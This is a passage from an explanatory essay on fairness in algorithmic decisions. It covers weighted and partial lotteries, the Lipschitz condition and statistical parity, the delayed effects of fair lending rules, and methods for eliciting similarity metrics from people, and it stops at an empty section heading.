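A weighted lottery looks much worse if one patient has a 99% chance of survival and the other has 1%. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that it would be very unfair if the weaker claimant won in such a case. Jain and colleagues accept the point and propose a partial lottery, which gives some places directly to the people with the strongest claims, none to those with the weakest, and the rest by lot to those in between.

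They tested this on records from 2003 of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland who had received no assistance. Of these people, 44% stayed out of work for at least a year. The aim was to pick the quarter most in need of help. When the researchers picked the people with the highest predicted risk of staying out of work that long, an average of 63.3% of those picked did so. They then gave half the places to the top eighth of the ranking and filled the rest by lottery from the next quarter. The average fell by only 0.8 percentage points.

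The loss is small partly because the predictions were poor. Even choosing entirely at random would have given about 44%. Poor predictions are still a reason for a lottery, because they give an institution little basis for a sharp cutoff.

Jain and colleagues also tried using a lottery only where the prediction was unstable. They trained 11 models on different halves of the data and gave places to everyone whom all 11 put in the top quarter. They then drew lots for the remaining places, with each person's chance depending on how many models had picked them. With random forest models, 32% of the places were allotted by lottery, and the share of people who really needed help fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. A lottery for the same number of places among people near the cut-off would have reduced it to 63.7%. Lenders might use this version for applicants with little credit history, whose scores are least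 informative.

Partial lotteries still have cut-offs, however. In the Swiss simulation, people just inside the top eighth are certain of a place, people just below it have roughly an even chance, and people just below the lottery group have no chance. The lottery replaces one large jump in probability with two smaller ones, and each could break the Lipschitz condition.

Goldberg and colleagues make this criticism of the lotteries that research funders use. In their example, eight proposals compete for two awards. One wins outright, and two others draw lots for the second award. If one reviewer raises a fourth proposal's score by one point, that proposal joins the lottery. Its chance rises from zero to a third, and the other two proposals' chances fall from a half to a third. In data from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, changing one review by one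 point could move an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

Their alternative is a straight-line rule like the bank's. Suppose a funder has two grants for four proposals, which score 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. It multiplies each score by 2, subtracts 0.6, and replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. The proposals' chances of being funded are then 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%, which add up to two grants. A funder that wants smaller differences between these chances uses a smaller multiplier and draws lots among more proposals.

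Konstantina Bairaktari and colleagues had already proved in 2023 that this rule is the best possible one under the condition of Dwork and colleagues, if the distance between two candidates is a fixed multiple of the difference in their scores. Goldberg and colleagues show that it is also nearly optimal at limiting the effect of a changed review. Neither guarantee implies the other. A rule can treat similar candidates alike on any given day and still produce very different results after a small change in the data, much as the lender above did when its costs rose from 0.49 to 0.51. A version of the exponential mechanism would also prevent such jumps, but with a weaker guarantee on the quality of the winners, and even the worst candidate would have a small chance of winning.

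### Objections to drawing lots

A lottery can produce results that look plainly wrong. Under the bank's straight-line rule, Maria has a 10% chance of refusal, and someone with a 12% risk has a 10% chance of approval. If the draws are independent, there is a 1% chance that the bank will refuse Maria and approve the riskier applicant. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* proposes a principle to prevent this, called "ex post validity": a funder may not support a proposal while turning down one that clearly dominates it. Funders can violate this principle when they draw lots among all proposals above a minimum standard. Goldberg and colleagues show that the principle can also conflict with smoothness, because it requires a hard cut-off when reviewers are sure of the exact order of all the proposals.

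Some critics dispute Broome's case for lotteries. Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, argues that hospitals should typically give such resources directly to the patients with the strongest claims, and that the arguments for lotteries apply to fewer cases than their supporters think. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, similarly find it far from obvious that weaker job candidates should have a chance. They note that Broome gives no argument for weighted lotteries beyond finding them plausible.

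Hedden and Raghavan add that a lottery may be less fair than no lottery even if Broome is right. Suppose two candidates ought to have chances of 90% and 10%. Hiring the better one, which amounts to chances of 100% and 0%, is closer to this than tossing a coin. This is a good argument against careless lotteries, but near a cut-off the same reasoning favours a lottery. If the right chances are 52% and 48%, tossing a coin is much closer to them than hiring the better candidate.

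Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, supplies some of the missing argument for Broome. She holds that cut-offs are sometimes unfair and that lotteries should not be reserved for exact ties, especially when the criteria are arbitrary and many institutions share them. But she adds that a creditworthy person has a claim to a loan from some bank, not from any particular one. This weakens the case for a lottery at a single lender with many competitors, since an applicant who narrowly misses its cut-off may still get a loan elsewhere.

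The public seems to dislike lotteries of this kind. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked 358 American adults what should happen when two equally good models disagree about someone. Participants compared the options in pairs. They chose a human expert in 79.5% of the pairs that included that option, and a random choice in only 27.9% of the pairs that included it. They usually preferred following one of the models and ignoring the disagreement to choosing at random, although for the person concerned that is about as arbitrary as a coin toss.

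In another experiment, reported in *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, participants decided which of two patients should get a ventilator. They left the choice to chance in only 20.3% of pairs, but 61.6% of participants did so at least once. Many people may therefore accept a lottery between patients they find hard to choose between, but reject it as a general method.

These preferences do not show that lotteries are unfair, and the human experts people prefer are also inconsistent. Jain and colleagues reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery because human prejudice tends to concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups. But as Meyer and colleagues note, American credit law requires lenders to justify refusals, and losing a lottery is an awkward justification, though sometimes a more honest one than a difference of two tenths of a percentage point.

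Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice altogether. Defendants do not compete for a limited number of acquittals, so a court should judge each case separately, and they think randomising the result would be unfair. If they are right, the Lipschitz condition is hard to apply to the prison sentences that trouble O'Neil most. The condition requires that two similar defendants on either side of a line between medium and high risk have similar chances of each sentence, and a court could arrange this only by treating the two categories alike or by drawing lots.

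Courts can also vary the length of a sentence in small steps, as a bank can vary the size of a loan. Broome would share out divisible goods like these in proportion to people's claims, without a lottery. The condition as Dwork and colleagues wrote it does not allow for this, because both of their measures compare the probabilities of outcomes and ignore how close the outcomes are to each other. Under these measures, a sentence of 24 months given with certainty is as far from one of 25 months given with certainty as prison is from release. A court that gave these sentences to two similar defendants would therefore break the condition.

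## When treating individuals alike closes gaps between groups

The Lipschitz condition requires that any two similar people be treated similarly, but O'Neil's complaint about inequality concerns whole groups. A bank can meet the condition and still approve far more people from one group than from another. Dwork and colleagues worked out how large that difference can get.

Statistical parity means that a protected group S and everyone outside it, T, receive each outcome at the same rate. If a bank approves 40% of each group, it satisfies parity, and if it approves 37% of S and 40% of T, it satisfies parity up to a bias of 0.03.

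Under parity, a person's outcome also doesn't reveal whether they belong to S. Suppose S has 300 members and T has 700. If the bank approves 40% of each group, it approves 120 people from S and 280 from T, so S makes up 30% of approved applicants, the same as its share of all applicants. Near-parity gives much weaker protection when an outcome is rare. If an insurer investigates 2% of S and 1% of T for fraud, the bias is only 0.01, but a member of S is twice as likely to be investigated as a member of T.

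### Wronging people at equal rates

Dwork and colleagues give three examples in which parity holds but individuals are still harmed. In one, an employer recruits finance graduates from both groups at equal rates and so misses the minority's best students, who studied engineering.

Another is the self-fulfilling prophecy. A bank approves 40 of 100 applicants from each group, but picks the 40 safest applicants from T and the 40 riskiest from S. If 2 borrowers from T and 10 from S then default, the bank can cite that record as a reason to stop lending to S. Tal Zarsky told the five computer scientists about a variant in hiring, where auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but pay less attention to whether it invited the best ones.

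In the remaining example, subset targeting, an advertiser shows an advertisement to 20% of each group, choosing members of S who will probably want the product and members of T who almost certainly won't. If the groups are equal in size, and half of the chosen members of S click on it but only 1% of the chosen members of T do, 98% of the people who click belong to S. The advertiser then has a list made up almost entirely of members of S, even though it showed the advertisement to both groups at the same rate.

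Parity for a group also doesn't protect smaller groups within it. Suppose 5% of HIV-positive people have AIDS. A company puts everyone with AIDS in one category, along with a random 5% of HIV-negative people. Parity holds because HIV-positive and HIV-negative people are placed in the category at the same rate. If the company then refuses everyone in the category, it excludes every person with AIDS and loses only 5% of its HIV-negative customers.

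### How far apart two groups are

Parity is therefore a poor definition of fairness on its own, but large gaps between groups still matter. To determine when the Lipschitz condition keeps these gaps small, Dwork and colleagues use the earthmover distance. The members of S are treated as a pile of earth spread over the positions they occupy, and the members of T as another pile of the same total weight. The earthmover distance is the smallest average distance the earth in the first pile must move to match the shape of the second.

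In symbols, let S(x) be the share of group S at position x, T(y) the share of T at position y, and h(x, y) the share moved from x to y. The earthmover distance is the smallest possible value of

Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y),

where the amounts leaving each x add up to S(x), the amounts arriving at each y add up to T(y), and no amount is negative.

The central theorem applies when D is total variation, no two people are more than 1 apart, and the distances form a metric, meaning that a detour through a third person is never shorter than the direct route. The largest gap in approval rates that a rule meeting the Lipschitz condition can produce then equals the earthmover distance between the groups.

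Suppose each applicant has a position on a scale from 0 to 1, and the distance between two applicants is the difference in their positions. Half of S is at 0.3 and half at 0.5, while half of T is at 0.5 and half at 0.7. Moving everyone in S up by 0.2 makes its distribution match T's, and no other way of matching them has a smaller average move, so the earthmover distance is 0.2. Under the condition, approval rates can therefore differ by at most 20 percentage points. A bank reaches that limit if it approves each person with a probability equal to their position, because it then approves 40% of S and 60% of T. A hard cut-off at 0.6 breaks the condition and would approve nobody in S and half of T.

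The gap cannot be larger than the smallest average distance needed to move S onto T. The plan that achieves this minimum matches members of S with members of T. Under the condition, the approval chances in each matched pair differ by no more than the distance between the two people, so averaged over all the pairs, the difference between the groups is no more than the average distance moved.

The proof that some rule reaches the limit uses linear programming duality. Finding the largest gap is a linear program whose unknowns are the approval chances p(x). It maximises the average of p over S minus the average over T, subject to p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with one unknown for each constraint in the first, and under conditions that hold in this case the two have the same best value. Here the dual is the earth-moving problem.

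The link is easier to see with an imaginary contractor who charges p(x) − p(y) to move a unit of earth from x to y. Customers hire him only if this never exceeds d(x, y), the cost of moving it themselves. His total income is the average of p over S minus the average over T, however he routes the earth. He can't earn more than the cheapest plan costs, and duality guarantees that some set of prices earns him exactly that much. Those prices also work as approval probabilities if the lowest is 0, because nobody is more than 1 away from the person with the lowest price, so no price can exceed 1.

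Under the stricter ratio measure, the earthmover distance is still an upper limit on the gap between groups, but rules may not be able to reach it. In the example, the largest possible gap falls from 20 points to about 9, with approval chances of roughly 41%, 50% and 59% at the three positions. A linear program can calculate the exact limit for any population, but Dwork and colleagues leave open whether that limit has a description as simple as the earthmover distance.

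### Why a compliant lender can leave a gap of 80 points

The theorem is reassuring when two groups are close together, but Dwork and colleagues also describe a case in which they are far apart. Group S is a tenth of the population, and the metric splits everyone into two clusters that roughly reflect credit scores. The following numbers are for a population of 1,000.

| | Low-credit cluster | High-credit cluster | Total |
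|---|---|---|---|
| S | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| T | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Suppose people in the same cluster are at distance 0 and people in different clusters are at distance 1. Making the distribution of S match that of T means moving 80% of S from the low cluster to the high one, so the earthmover distance is 0.8. If a lender advertises a good loan to the high cluster and a worse one to the low cluster, 10% of S and 90% of T see the good loan. The lender satisfies the condition because everyone in a cluster sees the same advertisement.

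A hostile lender could go further and replace the worse offer with a message meant to drive customers away. It would lose 90% of S but only 10% of T and still satisfy the condition.

This limits what the condition can do about inequality. If past disadvantage has left a group with lower incomes or worse payment records, and the metric counts those things, the condition permits a matching gap in treatment. In the credit records that Bakker and colleagues studied, White Americans had an average score of 719 and Black Americans 621. If a regulator set the distance between two people at their difference in score divided by 550, the length of the scale, a lender could approve each person with a probability equal to the fraction of the scale below their score. The lender would satisfy the condition while approving about 76% of White and 58% of Black applicants.

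Adding parity as a second requirement doesn't solve the problem. If all of S were in the low cluster, the lender would have to treat the members of T in that cluster like the members of S. To satisfy parity, the lender would then have to give the high cluster the same chances too. It would end up treating everybody identically, unable to act on its own view of who is a good customer.

### Fair affirmative action

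Dwork and colleagues therefore propose a compromise for cases where society wants equal rates anyway. It keeps parity and the Lipschitz condition within S and within T, but relaxes the condition between a member of S and a member of T. They add that this makes particular sense when comparisons between members of different groups are less reliable than comparisons within a group.

The method works in three steps:

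1. Assign each member of S a lottery over members of T. Taken together, the lotteries must cover T evenly, similar members of S must have similar lotteries, and the average distance between people and their counterparts should be as small as possible.
2. Add the lender's losses on members of S to its losses on the members of T who stand in for them.
3. Find the best rule for T alone under the Lipschitz condition, then treat each member of S like a counterpart drawn from their lottery.

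In the earlier example, the members of S at 0.3 and 0.5 are 0.2 apart, so their lotteries may differ by at most 0.2. One suitable choice gives members at 0.3 a 40% chance of a counterpart at 0.7, and those at 0.5 a 60% chance. Otherwise, their counterpart is at 0.5. Suppose the lender's best rule for T is still to approve people with a probability equal to their position.

| | Position | Approval chance before | Approval chance after |
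|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker half of S | 0.3 | 30% | 58% |
| Stronger half of S | 0.5 | 50% | 62% |
| Weaker half of T | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Stronger half of T | 0.7 | 70% | 70% |

Both groups now have an approval rate of 60%, but a member of S at 0.5 has a 62% chance of approval while a member of T at the same position has 50%. The rule also now barely distinguishes between stronger and weaker members of S, whose chances differ by only 4 points. Strong members of S therefore gain much less than weak ones and still do worse than strong members of T.

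A theorem guarantees that, on average, the treatment of a member of S breaks the condition by no more than the average distance to the counterparts. This guarantee is useful when the average distance is 0.2, but it rules out almost nothing at 0.8. In the two-cluster example, a low-credit member of S would have an 89% chance of seeing the good loan, while a low-credit member of T would have no chance of seeing it.

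The lender can also leave out the second step, so that its opinion of S has no influence. This might suit a lender that knows little about S, or one with special legal obligations because of past discrimination. Or the lender can change the metric itself, so that the strongest members of S count as similar to the strongest members of T. Some college admissions offices do something like this when they add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, on the grounds that the original scores don't reflect potential that people had no chance to develop.

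### When more loans hurt the borrowers

All of this assumes that approval is good for the person approved. Liu, Dean and colleagues asked what happens to borrowers' credit scores after approval in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). Moritz Hardt co-wrote both this paper and "Fairness Through Awareness", and O'Neil commented on a draft of the 2018 paper, according to its acknowledgements.

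In their simulations, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. Someone who repays with probability r can expect a change of 75r − 150(1 − r), which is positive only if r is above two thirds. A bank that loses $4 on a default for every $1 it earns on a repaid loan breaks even when r is 80%. Lending to people whose repayment probability is between 67% and 80% costs the bank money but raises their scores on average. Below 67%, lending costs the bank money and also lowers borrowers' scores on average.

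An invented group of 100 people illustrates the result. Twenty of them each have a 90% chance of repaying a loan, another twenty have a 75% chance, and the remaining sixty have a 50% chance. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

| Loans made | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 40 | +14.3 |
| 60 | +6.8 |
| 80 | −0.8 |

Without parity, the bank would make 20 loans to the group. If parity raises that to 40, the group gains. At 60, the group does worse than it would have without parity, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. At 80, the group's average score falls, which they call active harm.

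The effect of parity on the bank's lending depends on the sizes of the groups. The bank must choose one lending rate for both, so if the disadvantaged group is small, losses on it matter little and the bank chooses a rate close to the one it would pick for the majority. Small minorities are therefore most at risk of harm from parity.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers when the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, but not when it lost ten times as much and so lent more cautiously to everyone. Equality of opportunity, which requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay, caused no active harm in either case. In some populations, though, it can lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

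The model covers a single round of lending and treats a refusal as harmless, so it may make parity look worse than it is. Parity is also less likely to do harm if the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay. This second defence looks weak for American credit scores, because Bakker and colleagues found that Black borrowers fell behind more often than White borrowers with the same score.

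Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, asked whether a fairer rule might eventually be better for the lender too. Lending to an applicant just below the break-even point costs the lender little. If she repays, her score rises and she becomes a profitable customer, and if she defaults, the lender can refuse her next time.

Researchers compared two aims using the same credit data. The first was parity between groups. The second was to lower the refusal rate of whichever group the lender refused most often, without accepting fewer people from any group. Pursuing parity eventually raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700. Because white applicants made up 88% of the total, the lender did worse overall. Pursuing the second aim lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to 580, which improved the lender's later results,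 and left the cut-off for white applicants unchanged.

This is a more promising way to close a gap than turning away good applicants from the better-off group. But the comparison counts only the lender's results after borrowers' scores have changed, so it omits the extra defaults that happen while the scores are changing. The lender's measure of success matters too. In another simulation, where scores could only fall, the lender's decisions became more accurate through the same kind of feedback loop as Maria's expensive loan. Defaults had made Black applicants worse risks, so refusing them had become the correct decision.

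Both studies use separate cut-offs for each group, which may be illegal in lending.

### Whether the two kinds of fairness conflict

Benjamin Eva, a philosopher at Duke University, thinks a group-level rule can replace the Lipschitz condition. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (2024), he defends base rate tracking, under which the difference between two groups' average risk scores should equal the difference between their base rates. A group's base rate is the rate at which the predicted outcome occurs in it. If 14% of S and 9% of T default, their average scores should be 5 points apart. Any other gap would overstate or understate the difference between the groups.

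The ban on exaggeration is a group version of the Lipschitz condition, since it allows groups to receive different scores only to the extent that they actually differ. Eva prefers it because institutions can measure base rates, whereas there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two individuals. But measured base rates can be misleading, because crime records, for example, partly reflect where police patrol.

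Base rate tracking also misses some obvious wrongs. Suppose a lender swaps the scores of a strong applicant and a weak one, both from group S. The group's average stays the same, so the swap doesn't violate base rate tracking, though it would violate the Lipschitz condition if a suitable metric existed. Eva replies that many such swaps would show up in other group statistics, such as the share of good borrowers whom the lender wrongly rates as risky. That answer is reasonable for a regulator looking for widespread abuse, but it doesn't help one person with a bad score, such as Sarah Wysocki, because a single mistake barely changes a group's statistics.

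Like the Lipschitz condition, base rate tracking allows differences that past disadvantage has caused. Eva points out that someone can consider such scores fair and still favour the disadvantaged group when making the decision. Similar scores would then no longer guarantee similar treatment, and many researchers regard that as unavoidable.

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual argument. If a model gives one group lower scores, an institution that wants equal approval rates has to adjust the scores or cut-offs by group. Suppose it approves members of S above 620 and members of T above 660. Two applicants with a score of 640 then receive different decisions only because of their group, which breaks the Lipschitz condition however the regulator scales the distances.

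The bank could get around this, but not in a useful way. It could give everyone the same chance of approval. In the earlier example, it could also approve 40% of people at 0.3 and 0.7 and 60% of people at 0.5, choosing at random. Both groups would then have an approval rate of 50% and similar people would have similar chances, but the best applicants would be approved less often than the average ones.

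Most of the methods in the review therefore aim for a balance. A typical one trains a model to minimise its prediction error plus two penalties, one for gaps between groups and one for treating similar people differently. The model's builder chooses the weight of each penalty, and Benítez-Peña and colleagues found little guidance on how to choose. The evidence for these methods is also narrow, since 9 of the 16 works listed in the review used the same set of American census records, known as Adult.

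The review also reports a 2020 philosophical argument that the principles behind the fairness measures are compatible, and that they seem to conflict only because people apply the measures to data that social inequality has already shaped. The earlier example partly supports this. If members of S are at 0.3 and 0.5 only because of unfair obstacles, a regulator could add 0.2 to each of their positions. The two groups would then match exactly, so the earthmover distance between them would be zero, and every rule that satisfied the Lipschitz condition would also satisfy parity.

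Whether that adjustment helps anyone depends on what the positions measure. If a test understated the ability of people in S, adding 0.2 corrects a mistake. If the positions are accurate chances of repaying a loan, the adjustment doesn't change people's incomes, and a borrower at 0.3 will still probably default and have a worse credit record. Equal rates are much safer for benefits such as a place in a hospital's nursing programme, which does not leave the patient with a debt.

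## Who decides which people are similar

Under the bank's straight-line rule, Maria has a 90% chance of a loan. Daniel, an applicant whose default risk is 2 percentage points higher, has a 50% chance. The earlier metric, based on default risk alone, puts them 0.4 apart, so the Lipschitz condition permits the difference. Suppose Daniel's risk is higher only because an unpaid hospital bill went to debt collectors. A regulator who thinks illness should not count against a borrower would set the distance between him and Maria to 0, and the bank's rule would then violate the condition.

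The condition can't rule out any decision until someone specifies the distances between people, meaning how similar they are. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to these distances "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework.

### Where the metric might come from

Dwork and colleagues write that the metric should ideally capture who is truly similar for the task or, failing that, be society's best current approximation. They expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to provide it, but they point out that many institutions already have something like one. Lenders have credit scores, some colleges combine grades with test results, and advertisers treat buyers of one product in one postcode as similar to buyers of another product elsewhere. Dwork and colleagues want institutions to publish these metrics.

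A credit score makes a poor metric, though. "Fairness Through Awareness" notes that it looks more like a measure of quality than of similarity. One borrower may score 640 because she has had a single card for a year, and another because he has missed payments over two decades, yet the score puts them at distance 0. A lender that used its own score as the metric could also meet the fairness condition easily, because any rule whose approval chances rise gently enough with the score would satisfy it, whatever data went into the score.

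Medicine may be a more promising place to start, because doctors agree fairly well on which facts about a heart matter, while there is much less agreement on which facts matter about a tenant or a job applicant. AALIM, an IBM project, was meant to help cardiologists by finding earlier patients whose scans, heart sounds and reports resembled the current patient's, and showing what other doctors had concluded. Dwork and colleagues thought a health care metric could be developed from it, although it did not yet produce the distances they needed.

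Another option is to ask a panel of experts how far apart people are. A panel that spent one minute on each of the 499,500 pairs among a thousand applicants would need about four working years. The practical question is how few pairs the panel can judge and still get every distance within some factor of the right one. With a factor of 2, a pair that should be 0.1 apart might come out at 0.2, and a lender could then treat those two people twice as differently as it should.

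Comparisons between groups are the hardest, so Dwork and colleagues suggest a shortcut. A computer could first learn distances within the general population, and people who know the minority group well could then match each of its members to a counterpart outside it. In the example of the talented students, they would match a minority engineering graduate to a majority finance graduate. This takes one judgement per member of the minority instead of one per pair.

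A last idea was to let users of a website choose from a menu of metrics that protect different attributes, though the paper leaves open whether this makes sense. If one user chose a metric that ignores postcodes and another chose one that counts them, it is unclear which metric should determine how similar the two users are.

### The charge of emptiness

The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982) that the principle of treating like cases alike has no content of its own. Any two people are alike in some respects and different in others, so the principle applies only after someone has decided which respects matter. That decision requires a rule about what people are owed. Once the rule exists, Westen argued, an institution can apply it to each person separately, and comparing people adds nothing. If the law entitles everyone with a broken leg to treatment,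 a hospital that turns away one such patient breaks the law no matter how it treats the others.

Only half of this applies to the Lipschitz condition. The condition takes all its moral content from the metric, but the metric doesn't determine what anyone is owed. The lender with three applicants could satisfy the condition under the same metric by giving A a 100% chance of a loan or a 40% chance. The condition rules out only some combinations of decisions, such as giving A a 100% chance and B no chance when they are 0.1 apart, even though neither decision would be wrong by itself.

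Westen could answer that a regulator who knows enough to set the distances could set the approval chances directly, and sometimes that is true. But people who disagree about how much risk a bank should take can still agree that two applicants with the same record should have the same chance of approval. The condition lets a regulator enforce that rule while the bank decides the rest.

In "What's Fair about Individual Fairness?" (2021), the philosopher Will Fleisher argued that the computer scientists' condition cannot define fairness, because someone has to make moral judgements before there is a metric to apply. He also argued that similar treatment isn't enough for fairness, since an institution can treat everybody equally badly. Metrics learned from people's judgements may reflect their unconscious biases, he added, and for many tasks no metric can exist, because the values involved have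 no common scale. For example, there may be no correct number for the distance between a college applicant with excellent grades and one with good grades who nursed a sick parent. Fleisher concluded that the condition is one tool among several.

That conclusion seems right, and the tool still has a use. The lack of a common scale is less of a problem than it seems, because a regulator can set distances only for the pairs that people feel sure about and leave the others at 1, which imposes no direct limit under total variation. However, applicants then get the least protection where people disagree most. The objection about bias is harder to answer because it applies to every method of asking people for a metric.

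### Whether the records show people as they are

Even a regulator who knows which qualities should count may be unable to observe them. Friedler and colleagues focus on this problem in *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016). They separate the construct space, which holds people's true qualities, from the observed space, which holds the recorded data, and from a third space, which holds the decisions. As the survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) explains, individual fairness in this scheme means that people who are close in the construct space should get similar decisions. An institution can measure distances only in the observed space, so it has to assume something about how that space relates to the construct space.

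The "what you see is what you get" assumption is that the data preserve the true distances between people almost exactly. The "we're all equal" assumption is that groups do not differ in their true qualities, so any gap between them in the data comes from how people produced or recorded the data.

In *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018), Yeom and Tschantz use arrests to illustrate the problem. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest three quarters of the reoffenders in one group and half in the other. The recorded rates are then 30% and 20%. A metric based on the records would put typical members of the two groups 10 points apart, when the right distance is 0. But the records would look the same if the true rates were 30% and 20% and police arrested every reoffender, so nobody can tell from the records alone which assumption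 is correct.

*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out that the two assumptions contradict each other when the data show a gap between groups. But both could be wrong. The true gap might be 5 points, with policing responsible for the rest of the measured gap.

Evidence from outside the records can also help. The survey of drug use in Oakland and the laboratory results in the hospital study both suggested that the records were misleading. The evidence on American credit scores suggests the opposite, because the scores did not exaggerate the racial gap in later repayment. Whether that settles the distance between two borrowers depends on what the metric is meant to measure. The records are fairly accurate about the chance of repayment, but they mix up how responsibly someone behaves with the money they have and where that person grew up.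 A regulator cannot use more data to decide whether the metric should measure the chance of repayment or responsibility.

### Asking people for the metric

Several researchers have tried to obtain the distances from human judgement. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes an arbiter who knows the field and has no explicit biases. A lender can pick one reference person and ask the arbiter how far everyone else is from her, rather than asking about every pair. If one applicant is 0.5 from the reference person and another is 0.3 from her, the two applicants must be at least 0.2 apart, because the distance between any two people is at most the sum of their distances from a third. A lender that keeps the two applicants' chances of a loan within 0.2 of each other therefore respects the arbiter's metric for that pair.

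For 1,000 people, this takes 999 answers instead of 499,500. But the lender may be stricter than necessary, since the two applicants could really be as much as 0.8 apart. Adding more reference people reduces this problem. To cover applicants the arbiter has never seen, Ilvento has to assume that a computer can learn from examples whether someone lies within a given distance of a reference person. An arbiter without explicit biases may still have the unconscious ones that worry Fleisher.

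Some regulators might recognise unfair treatment when they see it but be unable to quantify it. Gillen and colleagues designed an algorithm for such regulators in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018). In each round, the algorithm assigns each of several applicants a chance of being selected, and the regulator identifies the pairs it treated too differently. Gillen and colleagues assume that the regulator's metric is a Mahalanobis distance, which is a straight-line distance calculated after weighting the recorded details, or combinations of them, by unknown amounts.

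The number of unfair decisions then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million roughly doubles it. The loss compared with the best fair rule grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. But people who apply early receive most of the unfair decisions, while the algorithm is still learning, and the regulator has to watch every round. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) drops the assumption about the form of the metric. An auditor again flags violations without stating a distance, and violations become rarer over time, though the guarantee is weaker.

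Jung and colleagues tried the idea on real people in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019). They showed 43 undergraduates records from COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants and said whether the two should be treated equally. The researchers gave no guidance about what fairness means. For each student, an algorithm searched for the most accurate way to predict reoffending that kept the predictions for any two defendants the student had marked as equal within a chosen gap of each other.

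This approach needs only a list of pairs, not distances, and Jung and colleagues prove that the accuracy and fairness carry over approximately to new people if there are enough judgements. But fifty pairs are a tiny fraction of the millions in the records. The method also produces 43 standards, and a court would have to choose one or combine them.

*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) reports another experiment, which compared several ways of learning a metric from people's ratings of defendants' risk. The methods predicted the ratings about equally well. They differed more in how well they identified which of two defendants was more similar to a third, a task closer to a metric's purpose.

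### What 234 people said about defendants

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) say in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* that no American statute or regulation has yet put individual fairness into practice. To help lawmakers, they asked whether a metric for comparing defendants should take account of race, sex or age. They used 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The defendants in each pair had similar criminal histories, but a model had rated one low risk and the other high risk. The 234 participants judged whether each difference in rating was fair. Some saw only the criminal histories, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age.

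| Information shown | Judgements of "fair" |
|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% |
| Criminal history and race | 55.9% |
| Criminal history and sex | 54.2% |
| Criminal history and age | 58.5% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless recommend that the metric count age and sex and ignore race. For age, they rely partly on American law, which lets governments classify people by age more freely than by race or sex, and partly on participants' written reasons. Of the 66 comments that mentioned age, 62% used it to defend the difference in ratings, often by saying that a younger person has more time left to commit crimes. Only 13 comments mentioned race, and most of those dismissed it.

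The first row of the table matters more for judging the metric than the comparison between rows does. By the researchers' logic, a good metric picks out pairs that people will say it is unfair to treat differently. Their starting metric used only criminal history, and participants said more than half the time that it was fair to treat its "highly similar" pairs differently. In the published example, one defendant had one earlier conviction and the other had two, which many people may have considered a real difference.

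### When communities disagree

Different groups may also want different metrics. *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) calculates how much scores have to change to satisfy them. Suppose four applicants have scores of 0, 4, 8 and 12. One community says that the first two applicants should be within 2 points of each other, and so should the last two. Another says the same of the middle two. The lender can satisfy either community without moving any score by more than 1 point. To satisfy both, it has to put each applicant within 2 points of the next. The first and last applicants can then be at most 6 points apart, so at least one of them must move by 3 points or more.

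In the worst case, satisfying every standard that might apply to n people requires n − 1 times as much change as satisfying the most demanding one. That case is artificial, but it shows how small, reasonable demands can add up to treating everyone nearly the same. A lender can avoid some of the extra change by asking more questions before it commits itself. For one version of the worst case, Shah proves that questions about who is similar are enough to find a change at most twice as large as necessary. Getting close to the smallest possible change can take many more answers about exactly how large a gap people will tolerate.

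Shah also describes a loophole in letting each community set its own standard. If the standards cover only comparisons within a community, a lender can satisfy all of them by giving everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1. Comparisons between communities matter most for O'Neil's complaint about inequality, and neither community can settle those alone.

### Learning which differences to ignore

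Mukherjee and colleagues rely more on data in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020). Their first method needs groups of people who should count as alike. Suppose the borrowers in each group have nearly the same payment record but live in postcodes whose average incomes differ by up to $40,000. The method would leave postcode income out of the distance because it varies among people who should count as alike. The second method uses pairs of people that someone has labelled similar or dissimilar, and fits the distance to those labels.

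Both methods approach the right metric as the data grow, if the statistical model behind them is correct. Training with the learned metrics improved fairness on three tasks prone to gender or racial bias. But somebody still has to judge which borrowers count as alike. If a bank grouped its borrowers by postcode, the same method would learn to treat postcode as important and might ignore payment records.

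### Fairness for most pairs

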